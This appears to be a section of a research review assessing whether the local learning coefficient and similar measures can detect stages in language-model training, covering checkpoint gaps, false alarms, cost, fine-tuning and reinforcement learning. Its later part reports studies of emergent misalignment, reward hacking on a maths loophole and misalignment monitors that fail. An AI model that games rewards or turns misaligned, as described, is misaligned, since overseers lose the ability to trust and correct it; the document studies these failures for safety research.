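### Gaps between checkpoints

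If a change begins and ends between two checkpoints, developers can't observe it separately from whatever else happened in that interval. Stage LM3, in which the language model's LLC dips by 1.57, runs from step 6,500 to step 8,500. If the developers had saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, the whole stage would have fallen between the checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 10,000. Assuming the LLC rose steadily through LM4, it would have risen by about 1.5 from its low point by step 10,000, almost cancelling the dip. The developers would have seen little more than a pause in the curve.

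Sparse checkpoints can also make separate transitions look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) follows the training of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The standard model seemed to improve at using contexts of every length at the same time. In a version trained to suppress attention patterns that follow grammatical structure, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest contexts. The researchers note that the standard model's breakthrough came later in training, when they were saving checkpoints less often, which might be why its improvements looked simultaneous.

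Finding the hidden breakthroughs required far denser measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the addition model's losses every 20 steps in 10,000-step runs, and they expect the signal to weaken if researchers have to use fewer checkpoints for larger models.

### Alarms with no known meaning

False alarms are as hard to count as misses. Some come from the estimator. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the language model's curve on several kinds of data, LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 on some, and the dip flattened out on others. They think the data were probably not responsible, and that the likelier cause was their raising nβ, the weight of the loss in the sampler, from 23 to 30. This modest change of settings may have moved a boundary by 1,000 steps, or half the length of the stage.

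Noise may also create false boundaries. LM5 split in some of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, but they drew no conclusion from this because the estimates are very noisy late in training. This is a problem for monitoring because LM5 is by far the longest stage.

An alarm without an explanation may still be correct. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during LM5. Wang and colleagues, studying the same kind of model, later noticed a first-layer head that attends almost entirely to the current token. Its interaction with several second-layer heads increased sharply toward the end of LM4 and dropped as sharply early in LM5. They don't fully understand what the head does, and they didn't show that it accounts for the LLC curve, but their finding means that one can't simply count LM5 as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate for a finished run therefore depends on how thoroughly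 people have looked for explanations.

Splitting the LLC by head and by data reduces misses but makes false alarms more likely. The language model has 16 attention heads, so with ten probe sets a developer would have 160 curves to watch. If each curve had a one per cent chance of a false alarm at a given checkpoint, and the errors were independent, at least one curve would raise a false alarm at 80 per cent of checkpoints. She could require stronger evidence from each curve, but she would then miss more of the small transitions that the extra curves were meant to reveal.

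### The dispute over how many there are

Critics of developmental interpretability have raised the same problem. One wrote in a forum discussion that only understanding transitions sounded useful for alignment, because tools that merely detect or locate them would be "firing all the time".

A proponent who had worked on the toy network replied that it was too early to know how many transitions occur when a large language model trains. If there are many, he expected them to vary in scale, with the larger ones easier to find. He gave the onset of in-context learning as an example of a large transition. His example of a small one was the point at which a network starts to store several features in the same few dimensions, which is a transition in toy models and so probably in larger ones. He compared the search for small transitions to physics, where probing shorter distances takes higher energies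 and better instruments. He therefore did not expect small transitions to overwhelm researchers, because they are hard to detect.

This addresses the worry about false alarms by accepting low recall, so a developer can't tell from the absence of an alarm whether a small transition happened. The proponent himself said the agenda might fail if there were a gap in the range of sizes, with a few large transitions that are easy to find even without new theory, while all the ones that matter for alignment are so small that studying them would take enormous computing power or very sophisticated ideas.

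The reply also works only if the size of a transition is a fair guide to its importance. When the reader suggested that large transitions might correspond to important gains in capability, such as the ability to reason in steps, the proponent agreed. That is plausible for general skills, which affect the loss on a lot of text, but much less plausible for a narrow behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances.

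Another critic doubted that researchers could treat transitions as separate events. The critic argued that transitions probably happen constantly and everywhere during the interesting part of training. Researchers would first have to divide the model into parts that each change at a distinct time, and such a division may not exist. Many transitions might also take up a large fraction of training, since a model's performance is often the average of many S-shaped curves.

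The quantization picture suggests how crowded training could become. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to its frequency. With the frequencies in their toy data, a network that learns its first quantum at step 100 would have learned about 27 by step 10,000 and about 139 by step 100,000. If each transition starting around step 100,000 takes 20,000 steps, about 19 new ones would begin before the first had finished. The numbers are illustrative, but under these assumptions the overlap increases as training continues.

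The proponents accepted that these concerns were reasonable and responded with the LLC for individual heads. This partly addresses the concerns by showing that researchers can separate two overlapping transitions in a model with 16 heads, once they have a good idea of which parts and which data to examine. The critic also pointed out that ordinary tests easily found the changes in these small transformers. Proponents answered that the stages with a falling LLC in the regression model are an exception, since the loss hardly shows them and nobody would have known in advance to watch the layer-normalization weights.

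### Measuring recall with planted abilities

Researchers could measure recall by planting abilities in the training data, so that they know what there is to find, and then checking how many the detector flags. The toy data set with 500 subtasks would be a natural starting point, because researchers can test each subtask separately and see when the network learns it. A more realistic version would mix artificial tasks into ordinary text.

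1. Plant abilities that vary in frequency and difficulty, and train control models on the same data without them.
2. Save checkpoints often, test every ability at each one, and record when it appears. Discard abilities that the model learned gradually or not at all.
3. Give the checkpoints to analysts who don't know what was planted or when it appeared, and have them fix the detector's settings before they start.
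4. Count a transition as detected if an alarm comes within a set number of steps of it.
5. Report recall separately for large and small transitions, along with the alarms that match nothing and those raised by the control models.

The researchers should choose the width of the window in the fourth step carefully, because a wide window lets many random alarms count as successes. Suppose a run of 50,000 steps contains 20 planted transitions, and an alarm counts as a success if it comes within 500 steps before or after one. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 20,000 steps, so an alarm at a random time would have a 40 per cent chance of success. The researchers should therefore compare the detector with one that raises the same number of alarms at random times.

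Deciding what counts as one transition is harder. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a component of its own with one shared by several tasks. On one task, the loss dropped halfway when the network learned the task's own component, paused, and dropped again when it learned the shared one. Such a task involves two transitions, one of which it shares with other tasks. As they point out, you can't tell from a sudden improvement on a task whether the network acquired one computation or several. The list should therefore consist of components rather than tasks.

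Researchers can't fully control which components a network learns. In one experiment, Minniti and colleagues varied how often a simple task and a more complex one built on it appeared in the training data. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simple task first. When the complex task was five times as common, the network mostly learned that one first, apparently by a shortcut. The network may learn a different structure from the one researchers planted in the data, so they have to test each checkpoint to find out which one it has.

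To claim with 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 95 per cent, a developer needs to test at least 59 independent transitions and detect all of them. If recall were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of detecting all n transitions would be 0.95^n, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 transitions and 4.8 per cent for 59. If she misses one, she needs 93 transitions in total.

| Recall to be shown, with 95% confidence | Transitions needed if none is missed | If one is missed | If two are missed |
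|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The existing evidence is thin by this standard. The LLC detected the induction stages in all five language models that Hoogland and colleagues trained. Five detections out of five support only the claim that recall is at least 55 per cent for induction heads in models of that design.

Planting 59 abilities in one model wouldn't be enough, because the detections wouldn't be independent. If the sampler's settings are poorly suited to that model, the detector may miss most of its transitions. The experiment needs many models, preferably with different architectures and training data.

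Even then, the result would directly apply only to abilities like the planted ones. Artificial tasks have clear boundaries, and researchers choose them because a network learns them abruptly. If most abilities in a language model depend on several pieces learned at different times, as the Pythia comparison suggests, a detector would probably do worse on them than on parity problems. A low score on planted abilities would therefore be strong evidence against a detector, stronger than a high score would be in its favour.

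## Can a full-size training run be tracked this way?

Researchers have estimated the LLC during the training of language models about 2,000 times larger than the two-layer model with stages LM1 to LM5. The larger models' curves show much less structure, and it is hard to tell whether that comes from the models, the choice of checkpoints or the estimator.

### LLC curves for models with billions of parameters

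Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC for Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. These appear to be the largest language models with a published LLC curve over training. The research group EleutherAI trained all of them on the same data in the same order for 143,000 steps and published checkpoints along the way. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and the LLC rose smoothly over that range in every model with more than 70 million parameters. The plateau method would therefore find few, if any, stage boundaries in those models.

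The large models may still have gone through stages that the LLC curve missed. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that one Pythia step processes 2,097,152 tokens. At that rate, the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, the best-known transition, corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400. If Pythia followed the same schedule, the first checkpoint in the LLC curve came about two-thirds of the way through that window. Urdshals and colleagues also left out the last 37 per cent of the run because the original training seemed unstable there.

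The sampler's settings are another reason for caution. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler of the kind Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, with an nβ of 30 and a localization strength γ of 300. By the same calculation as for the two-layer model, a direction whose loss is exactly w² would contribute about 0.08 to the estimate instead of the correct 0.5. The chains were also shorter in the larger models, although the step size there was much smaller. Each chain ran for 200 steps with a step size of 10⁻³ in the 14-million-parameter model, and for 100 steps with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the largest. Chains this short may not have levelled off, so the estimates may be too low.

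The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, hypothesizing that the distortion doesn't change much during training.

They also checked the estimates against something they could measure directly, which is how coarsely one can round a model's parameters before its loss rises by 0.5. The theory predicts that a model with d parameters needs about

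(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter to keep the rise in loss below ε. Over much of training, models with a higher estimated LLC did tolerate less rounding, and straight lines fitted the relationship very closely (R² of at least 0.98).

This is weaker support than the figure suggests. Both quantities rise steadily during training, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common, and the fits leave out some checkpoints. The formula also gets the absolute values wrong. With a λ of 500, 6.9 billion parameters and an ε of 0.5, it predicts less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, whereas even a choice between two values takes a whole bit. This failure isn't decisive, because the formula applies in the limit of small ε, but the check supports only the direction of the curve, not its height. A better test would use a model whose LLC falls for a while, as it did in the small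 transformers, and see whether the model becomes easier to compress at the same time.

Odd values are also hard to interpret. At step 90,000 the smallest model's estimate was so large that Urdshals and colleagues suspected unstable training and excluded the checkpoint from most comparisons. A developer who saw such a spike during a run would have to determine whether it came from the model or the sampler. Checkpoint files can be faulty too. The files published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model load identical parameters, according to *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. Urdshals and colleagues presumably loaded a different version, since their curve for that model rises.

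Like Howe, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective. The Pythia results don't provide even that kind of evidence, because Urdshals and colleagues were studying compression and didn't look for changes inside the models that would explain the shape of the curves.

Susceptibilities, a related tool, have had some success in identifying structure at scale. They measure how the geometry around one part of a network responds to a small shift in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses them to group the patterns that Pythia-14M has learned into 510 interpretable clusters, about half of which match features found with a different technique. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters could help a developer interpret an alarm, but they don't show when the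 patterns formed.

### What monitoring would cost

Computing time seems to be a smaller problem than reliability. For Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps for each LLC estimate. Each step used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one estimate processed about 52 million tokens, as many as 25 training steps. Estimating the LLC at all 154 of Pythia's public checkpoints would therefore take as much computation as 3,850 training steps, or 2.7 per cent of the run.

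The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of one checkpoint, in training steps | Cost of the whole curve, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 800 sampling steps, 154 checkpoints | 25 | 2.7% |
| 400 sampling steps | 12.5 | 1.3% |
| 50,000 sampling steps | 1,563 | 168% |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 25 | 25% |
| Ten probe sets | 250 | 27% |
| A separate estimate for each of 1,024 attention heads | 25,600 | about 28 times the run |

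The number of sampling steps is the least certain assumption. Urdshals and colleagues used 400 for their largest models, but nobody can tell whether 400 is enough because the true λ of those models is unknown. Lau and colleagues used 50,000 for linear networks of a million parameters. With that many steps, monitoring would take more compute than training.

A developer would need the denser checkpoints and the extra probe sets to catch short or specialized transitions. The last row uses the number of heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Running the estimate for every head at every checkpoint is not feasible, so the developer would have to choose a few heads or wait until the whole-model curve shows a possible transition.

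The table also leaves out calibration. Trying five values for each of three sampler settings in every combination would take 125 estimates, almost as many as the full curve. The table also assumes that sampling takes as much compute per token as training, which may not hold for small batches. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a high-end Nvidia processor. The chains are independent, so using four H200s could cut this to about an hour.

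In longer training runs, the estimates process a smaller share of the tokens used for training. OLMo-2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and 154 estimates of the same length would process only 0.2 per cent as many. But the share falls only if the sampler doesn't need more steps as models grow.

### Stages that other methods find at scale

Other researchers have looked for stages in large models without estimating the LLC. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained 18 of the models themselves, six for each of three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV). At each checkpoint they compared the probabilities the model gave to about 78,000 words with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often a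 word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data.

The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the probabilities of word pairs, and then those of sequences of up to five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined. This order was the same for all model sizes, both data sets and all three architectures, which is good evidence that part of a model's development is predictable. But the phases are overlapping peaks in smooth curves, and the method can only find phases in which the predictions follow these simple statistics.

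Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured geometry inside the model, but of its internal states rather than its loss landscape. They ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, recorded the final layer's state at the last token of each, and calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which these states spread. The loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank went through three phases:

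1. In the warm-up phase, while the developers were still raising the learning rate, the states collapsed onto a few directions.
2. The states then spread out, and the effective rank grew two- to threefold. The model's answers came to match n-gram statistics most closely near the end of this phase.
3. The states contracted again around their main directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase.

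The phases appeared in both families and in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Later in the run, OLMo-2 7B seemed to go through further rounds of expansion and contraction, so a developer couldn't assume that the third phase was the last.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, tracked the internal states of 96 long documents from layer to layer, measuring how distinguishable each document was from the others and how many directions its tokens varied in. In eight trained models, both quantities settled into the same small region within the first few layers. In networks with random parameters, they usually drifted away from it. Song and colleagues also examined 19 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and describe its training as a phase transition, after which the network's layers pull documents into this region. This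 is a single coarse change from an untrained to a trained model, and it gives little help with recognizing a new ability.

### Whether the stages agree

These studies broadly agree that models learn short-range patterns before longer ones, as Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model did. But much of the agreement on larger models comes from the same Pythia runs, so the studies are not independent confirmations.

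The measures differ in how many stages they show and where the boundaries fall. The turn from expansion to contraction that Li and colleagues found has no visible counterpart in the LLC curves, unless it happened before step 2,000. Both results can be right, because a model can spread its internal states over fewer directions without its loss landscape becoming more degenerate. But a developer who relied on one measure could miss stages that another would show.

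Even two measures of the same ability can differ on when it appeared in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred the incorrect "is" after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the finished model's readout to the same internal state gave the correct "are". The internal state already contained the information, but the model had not yet learned to express it.

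He et al. found that the readout in the Pythia models they examined reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, before the LLC curves begin. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the gap between what the internal state encoded and what the model answered closed sooner, and the final loss changed little. A behavioural test early in training may therefore show when the readout developed rather than when the ability did.

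The same training stage can also matter less in a larger model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They disabled heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally for learning a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads hurt this learning no more than disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it a lot.

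Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed their role later in training. A developer who detected the induction stage and concluded that the model could now learn from examples in its prompt would be too early. She would need to detect the later change separately, and nobody has shown that tracking the LLC would reveal it.

Researchers could use public checkpoints to test whether the LLC, the effective rank and the n-gram correlations agree. They would calculate all three for the same models, mark the boundaries separately for each measure, and check whether the boundaries lie closer together than chance would predict. This would require checkpoints from the first 2,000 steps, where public ones are sparse.

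### Why fine-tuning is harder

In fine-tuning, by contrast, tracking can take more compute than training because the run is so short. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 16,000 tokens each processes 16 million tokens, while a single LLC estimate with 800 sampling steps would process more than three times as many. Shorter chains or smaller batches would reduce the compute but make the estimates noisier. There might also be too little time to trace a curve, since the models that Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned by updating all the weights had finished changing internally by step 10.

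Measuring the geometry once, before fine-tuning starts, is not a safe substitute for tracking it during the run. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can undo a model's safety training. In this theory, the first updates barely move the model along the directions in parameter space that safe behaviour depends on, so the run looks harmless. The curvature of the new objective then steers training into those directions. Early on, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of steps, so it could be 256 times greater at step 200 than at step 50.

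It is also unclear which loss to use when tracking fine-tuning. The starting model is near a minimum of the pretraining loss, but fine-tuning moves it toward a minimum of a different loss, so for most of the run it may not be close to a minimum of either. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain abilities that models gain through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

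Measures that take less compute also need recalibrating. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank rose when developers trained a model on example answers or on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but fell when they used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Neither a rise nor a fall is a warning in itself, and a threshold chosen on one kind of training could be wrong for the other.

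### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. The standard theory of the LLC doesn't apply here because training maximizes reward rather than the probability of a correct answer. The data also change during training, since the model generates them.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to deal with both problems. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the policy's own. To judge a new policy from an episode that an older policy produced, they multiply the episode's result by the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies would have taken those actions. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know them.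 With these changes, they proved a familiar formula for the free energy,

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where n is now the number of episodes, G the regret and λ the LLC of the regret landscape.

The proof assumes that no episode can get more reward than the best policy would get on average from the same starting point, which rules out lucky outcomes. Training on maths problems marked by a program might satisfy this condition, but training with unpredictable users or websites generally wouldn't.

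They tested the theory on a neural network that moves a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped abruptly and the estimated LLC rose. Across 25 runs, the LLC averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

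The estimates varied a lot, with standard deviations of 47 and 85 in the second and third phases, so a developer could see the jumps within a run but couldn't always identify the phase from a single value. In every run, the LLC fell gradually during the last phase while the mouse's policy hardly changed, so an alarm triggered by any decrease would have gone off falsely. The phases also depended on the training settings. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions, and when they discounted future rewards less, the network skipped the middle phase.

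Applying this to a language model would be much harder, because each token it writes is an action. If a small change to the parameters made every token in a 1,000-token answer one per cent more likely, the ratio of probabilities for the whole answer would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so a few answers could dominate the estimate. The developer could avoid the ratios by having the model write new answers at every sampling step. With 800 steps and 32 answers per step, one estimate at one checkpoint would require 25,600 answers, or about 26 million tokens.

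## Do the detected stages correspond to dangerous capabilities or goals?

The stages researchers have found with the LLC match ordinary steps in learning, such as picking up bigrams and common longer sequences, forming induction heads, and inferring a rule from examples. None of these abilities is dangerous in itself, and almost any useful language model needs most of them.

Nobody appears to have published an LLC curve for a model that was learning something hazardous, such as finding security flaws in software or deceiving the people who oversee it. The case for using the LLC as a safety tool therefore depends on extrapolating from large harmless changes to large harmful ones. That extrapolation fails if harmful traits form too gradually to produce a stage, or if a harmful trait and a harmless one produce the same curve.

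### Better on typical inputs, worse on unusual ones

The regression model's third and fourth stages, LR3 and LR4, come closest to a safety problem, because the model kept improving on typical sequences while it got worse on unusually large inputs. A developer who tested it only on data like the training data would have seen steady improvement and missed the change reflected in the falling LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues describe the model in these stages as specializing to its training distribution. The simplification seems to have begun near the end of LR2, when the vectors that represent tokens and positions started to collapse into the same small part of the internal state and several attention heads settled into patterns that no longer depended on the input. A model that uses less of its input can still do well as long as the input stays typical.

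A model might similarly get better at refusing harmful requests in their usual wording while becoming less reliable at refusing oddly worded ones. If that happened through a simplification like the regression model's, a falling LLC would be a good reason to test the model on oddly worded prompts.

Nobody has shown that safety training works this way, though. The regression model lost accuracy on a calculation, but it didn't gain an ability or start pursuing a different goal. The curve also didn't show which inputs the model had become less accurate on. Hoogland and colleagues found the decline by testing the model on inputs of different sizes.

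A fall in the LLC isn't a reliable sign of fragility either. The LLC also fell when the language model's previous-token heads began to form, and in the last phase of the gridworld experiment by Elliott and colleagues, when the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

### How a smooth change can look like a jump

Watching for abrupt changes only helps with traits that arrive abruptly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that when a language model's abilities seem to appear suddenly, the jump can come from the way researchers score the model. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently of the others. As its accuracy on single tokens rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump.

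Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise the same concern about misalignment, for which nobody has a smooth, well-calibrated measure. A common method is to have a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, then count the answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Suppose the alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, every answer is coherent, and the average score falls steadily during fine-tuning:

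| Average alignment score | Share of answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% |
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average falls by 15 points from each row to the next. A plot of the right-hand column alone would show almost nothing for half of the run, then a sudden change.

This argument removes one kind of evidence that harmful traits arrive abruptly, but it doesn't show that they arrive gradually. A smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, as in the artificial data set of 500 subtasks, where many separate jumps added up to a smooth average. The LLC has the advantage of not depending on a judge's cutoff. A developer would still want to know when the share of harmful answers rises sharply, even if the underlying scores changed smoothly, because that share is what users encounter.

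### Repeating the emergent-misalignment experiment

Emergent misalignment is the obvious harmful trait to test because researchers can produce it on purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner and colleagues then built a minimal version of the experiment and described a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a matching change inside the model. Hennick and Corlouer also treat emergent misalignment as a transition in their test of the loss-covariance method.

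In July 2026, Rao and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce the transition and test whether it could be reversed. They froze the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, and trained only adapters. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. One version had a single rank-1 adapter, as in the earlier work, and the other had rank-32 adapters on all targeted layers.

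The training data were 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. Each run had three phases of about 700 steps, alternating between harmful and safe answers. Some runs started with harmful answers and others with safe ones. Rao and colleagues measured misalignment by asking the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and grading its answers with a judge model.

They also looked for the internal transition by measuring how sharply the adapter's path turned. For each step, they subtracted the adapter's current position from its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. If the adapter moves in a straight line, the vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. They ignored steps where the adapter had barely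 moved, since noise would dominate the angle.

This measure of rotation spiked at about step 200 in the first harmful phase. In the safe phase and the second harmful phase it rose and fell repeatedly instead, and the swings became larger and more frequent in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues saw no correlation between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers, and they doubt that the measure helps to explain the model's behaviour. A developer who used it as an alarm would have been alerted once, in the first phase, and would have had no usable signal when misalignment returned.

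The misaligned behaviour was also less stable than it first appeared. After the first harmful phase, about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment rate. In the rank-1 version, the safe data also seemed to give lasting protection, because the model stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues trained it on harmful answers again.

They noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to the same length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. They report similar trends for bad medical advice. They don't explain why length had this effect, but a superficial feature of the data had produced what looked like a sudden and permanent change in the model's values.

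The study is limited to one model and mainly one kind of data. Rao and colleagues measured the rotation in the rank-1 adapter but compared it with a misalignment curve labelled as coming from the rank-32 version. Unless the label is wrong, the two measurements come from different runs. They also tested behaviour at far fewer checkpoints than they used for the rotation, so they could have missed a brief rise in misalignment near step 200. The results are good evidence that the rotation signal isn't dependable, but they don't rule out a transition in the original experiment. Rao and colleagues don't deny that emergent misalignment exists, but they conclude that earlier demonstrations may have made it look more robust than it is.

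### Misalignment as ordinary generalization

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data, as one would expect from ordinary generalization. The paper tests this on 12 combinations of a model and a harmful data set, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

1. Run the fine-tuning prompts through the original model, record its internal state for each, and average these states.
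2. Do the same for 822 ordinary user prompts, and measure how far each one's state lies from that average.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data.
4. Have a judge model score how harmful its answers to the 822 prompts are.

Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern did not arise simply because nearby prompts elicit worse answers. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Predictions for single prompts would be noisier.

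The format of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment also differed between data sets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. A monitor that tracks a fixed "misalignment direction" may therefore be unreliable, although the monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built from seven trait directions did work on data sets it hadn't seen.

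If Li and colleagues are right, developers could forecast some of the damage before fine-tuning starts by comparing the training data with the prompts they care about. But the evidence concerns which prompts go wrong and shows little about when this happens during training. A model's misalignment could be predictable and still emerge within a few training steps.

The relation between misalignment and training loss is more useful evidence on timing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several models on different kinds of harmful data and found that misalignment usually grew with the logarithm of the improvement in training loss, with some fluctuations. In those settings, misalignment depends mostly on how much the model has learned from the harmful data, so the loss curve already provides much of the warning. In other cases, the loss dropped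 quickly and then levelled off, which made it less informative.

Zhang and colleagues also consider whether fine-tuning partly undoes earlier safety training, so that behaviour from pretraining returns. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the misaligned models' scores correlated weakly with the pretrained model's in most cases, at about 0.3 on average. If some misalignment is old behaviour returning, the model may not need to build much new structure, and a monitor that looks for new structure could miss the change.

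### Evidence that harmful behaviour can arrive quickly

There is also evidence of fast change that doesn't depend on a cutoff. *Emergent Misalignment*, a set of workshop slides by Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or mathematical answers with different amounts of corruption. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had a judge score the model from 0 to 100 for "evil" (intent to harm or manipulate) and hallucination (inventing facts).

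With medical data, the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, in the first 3 to 4 per cent of training. By step 20 it had reached 31 with the mildly corrupted data and 47 with the strongly corrupted data, while the runs on clean data stayed near zero. So large a change within a few checkpoints is hard to attribute to the metric, because the scores were on a graded scale.

With mathematical data, the onset came at steps 160 to 186, but the evil score stayed below 1, so there was little to detect. The slides also claim that hallucination preceded evil by 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps). That figure can't describe the gap between the two onsets in the medical runs, because evil was already rising by step 16.

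A change can be fast without being abrupt in the sense that matters for the LLC. If the learning rate is high enough, a model can move smoothly through most of the change in 20 steps, with no qualitative reorganization. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to slow the training down and see whether the change stretches out evenly or still happens all at once.

Another case is reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems that contained a loophole. The reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps. When they scored the model without the loophole, its performance peaked at about 0.5, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the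 data, and reached zero after two.

They then compared the main direction in which training had moved the weights by checkpoint 20 with the direction by checkpoint 80. In a run without hacking, the similarity was around 0.8 on average, where 1 means no change of direction. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1. When they allowed updates only along directions learned from a short period of clean training, the model took much longer to start hacking. In the strictest version, the model hadn't reached the hacking regime after 400 steps.

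This is the most direct sign that a harmful change can show up in the geometry of training, although Deng and colleagues measured the path of the weights, not the loss landscape. The evidence is preliminary. They compared only two checkpoints, and the hacking was already under way by the second, so the change of direction may be a consequence of hacking and useless as a warning. They also measured cheating on maths problems, which is narrower than broad misalignment.

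In the Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that broad misalignment can appear as models learn to hack rewards in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues cite this result but tested only supervised fine-tuning, and they leave open whether their account extends to reinforcement learning. If broad misalignment tends to accompany reward hacking, developers could test for hacking as a warning sign of misalignment. This would work whether the misalignment came gradually or abruptly, and it wouldn't need the LLC.

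### Goals are different from capabilities

A capability is something a model can do, and developers who suspect a model has one can usually test for it directly. A goal here means the outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across different situations, including ones that training didn't cover. Two models with the same capabilities and training loss can still pursue different outcomes in a new situation.

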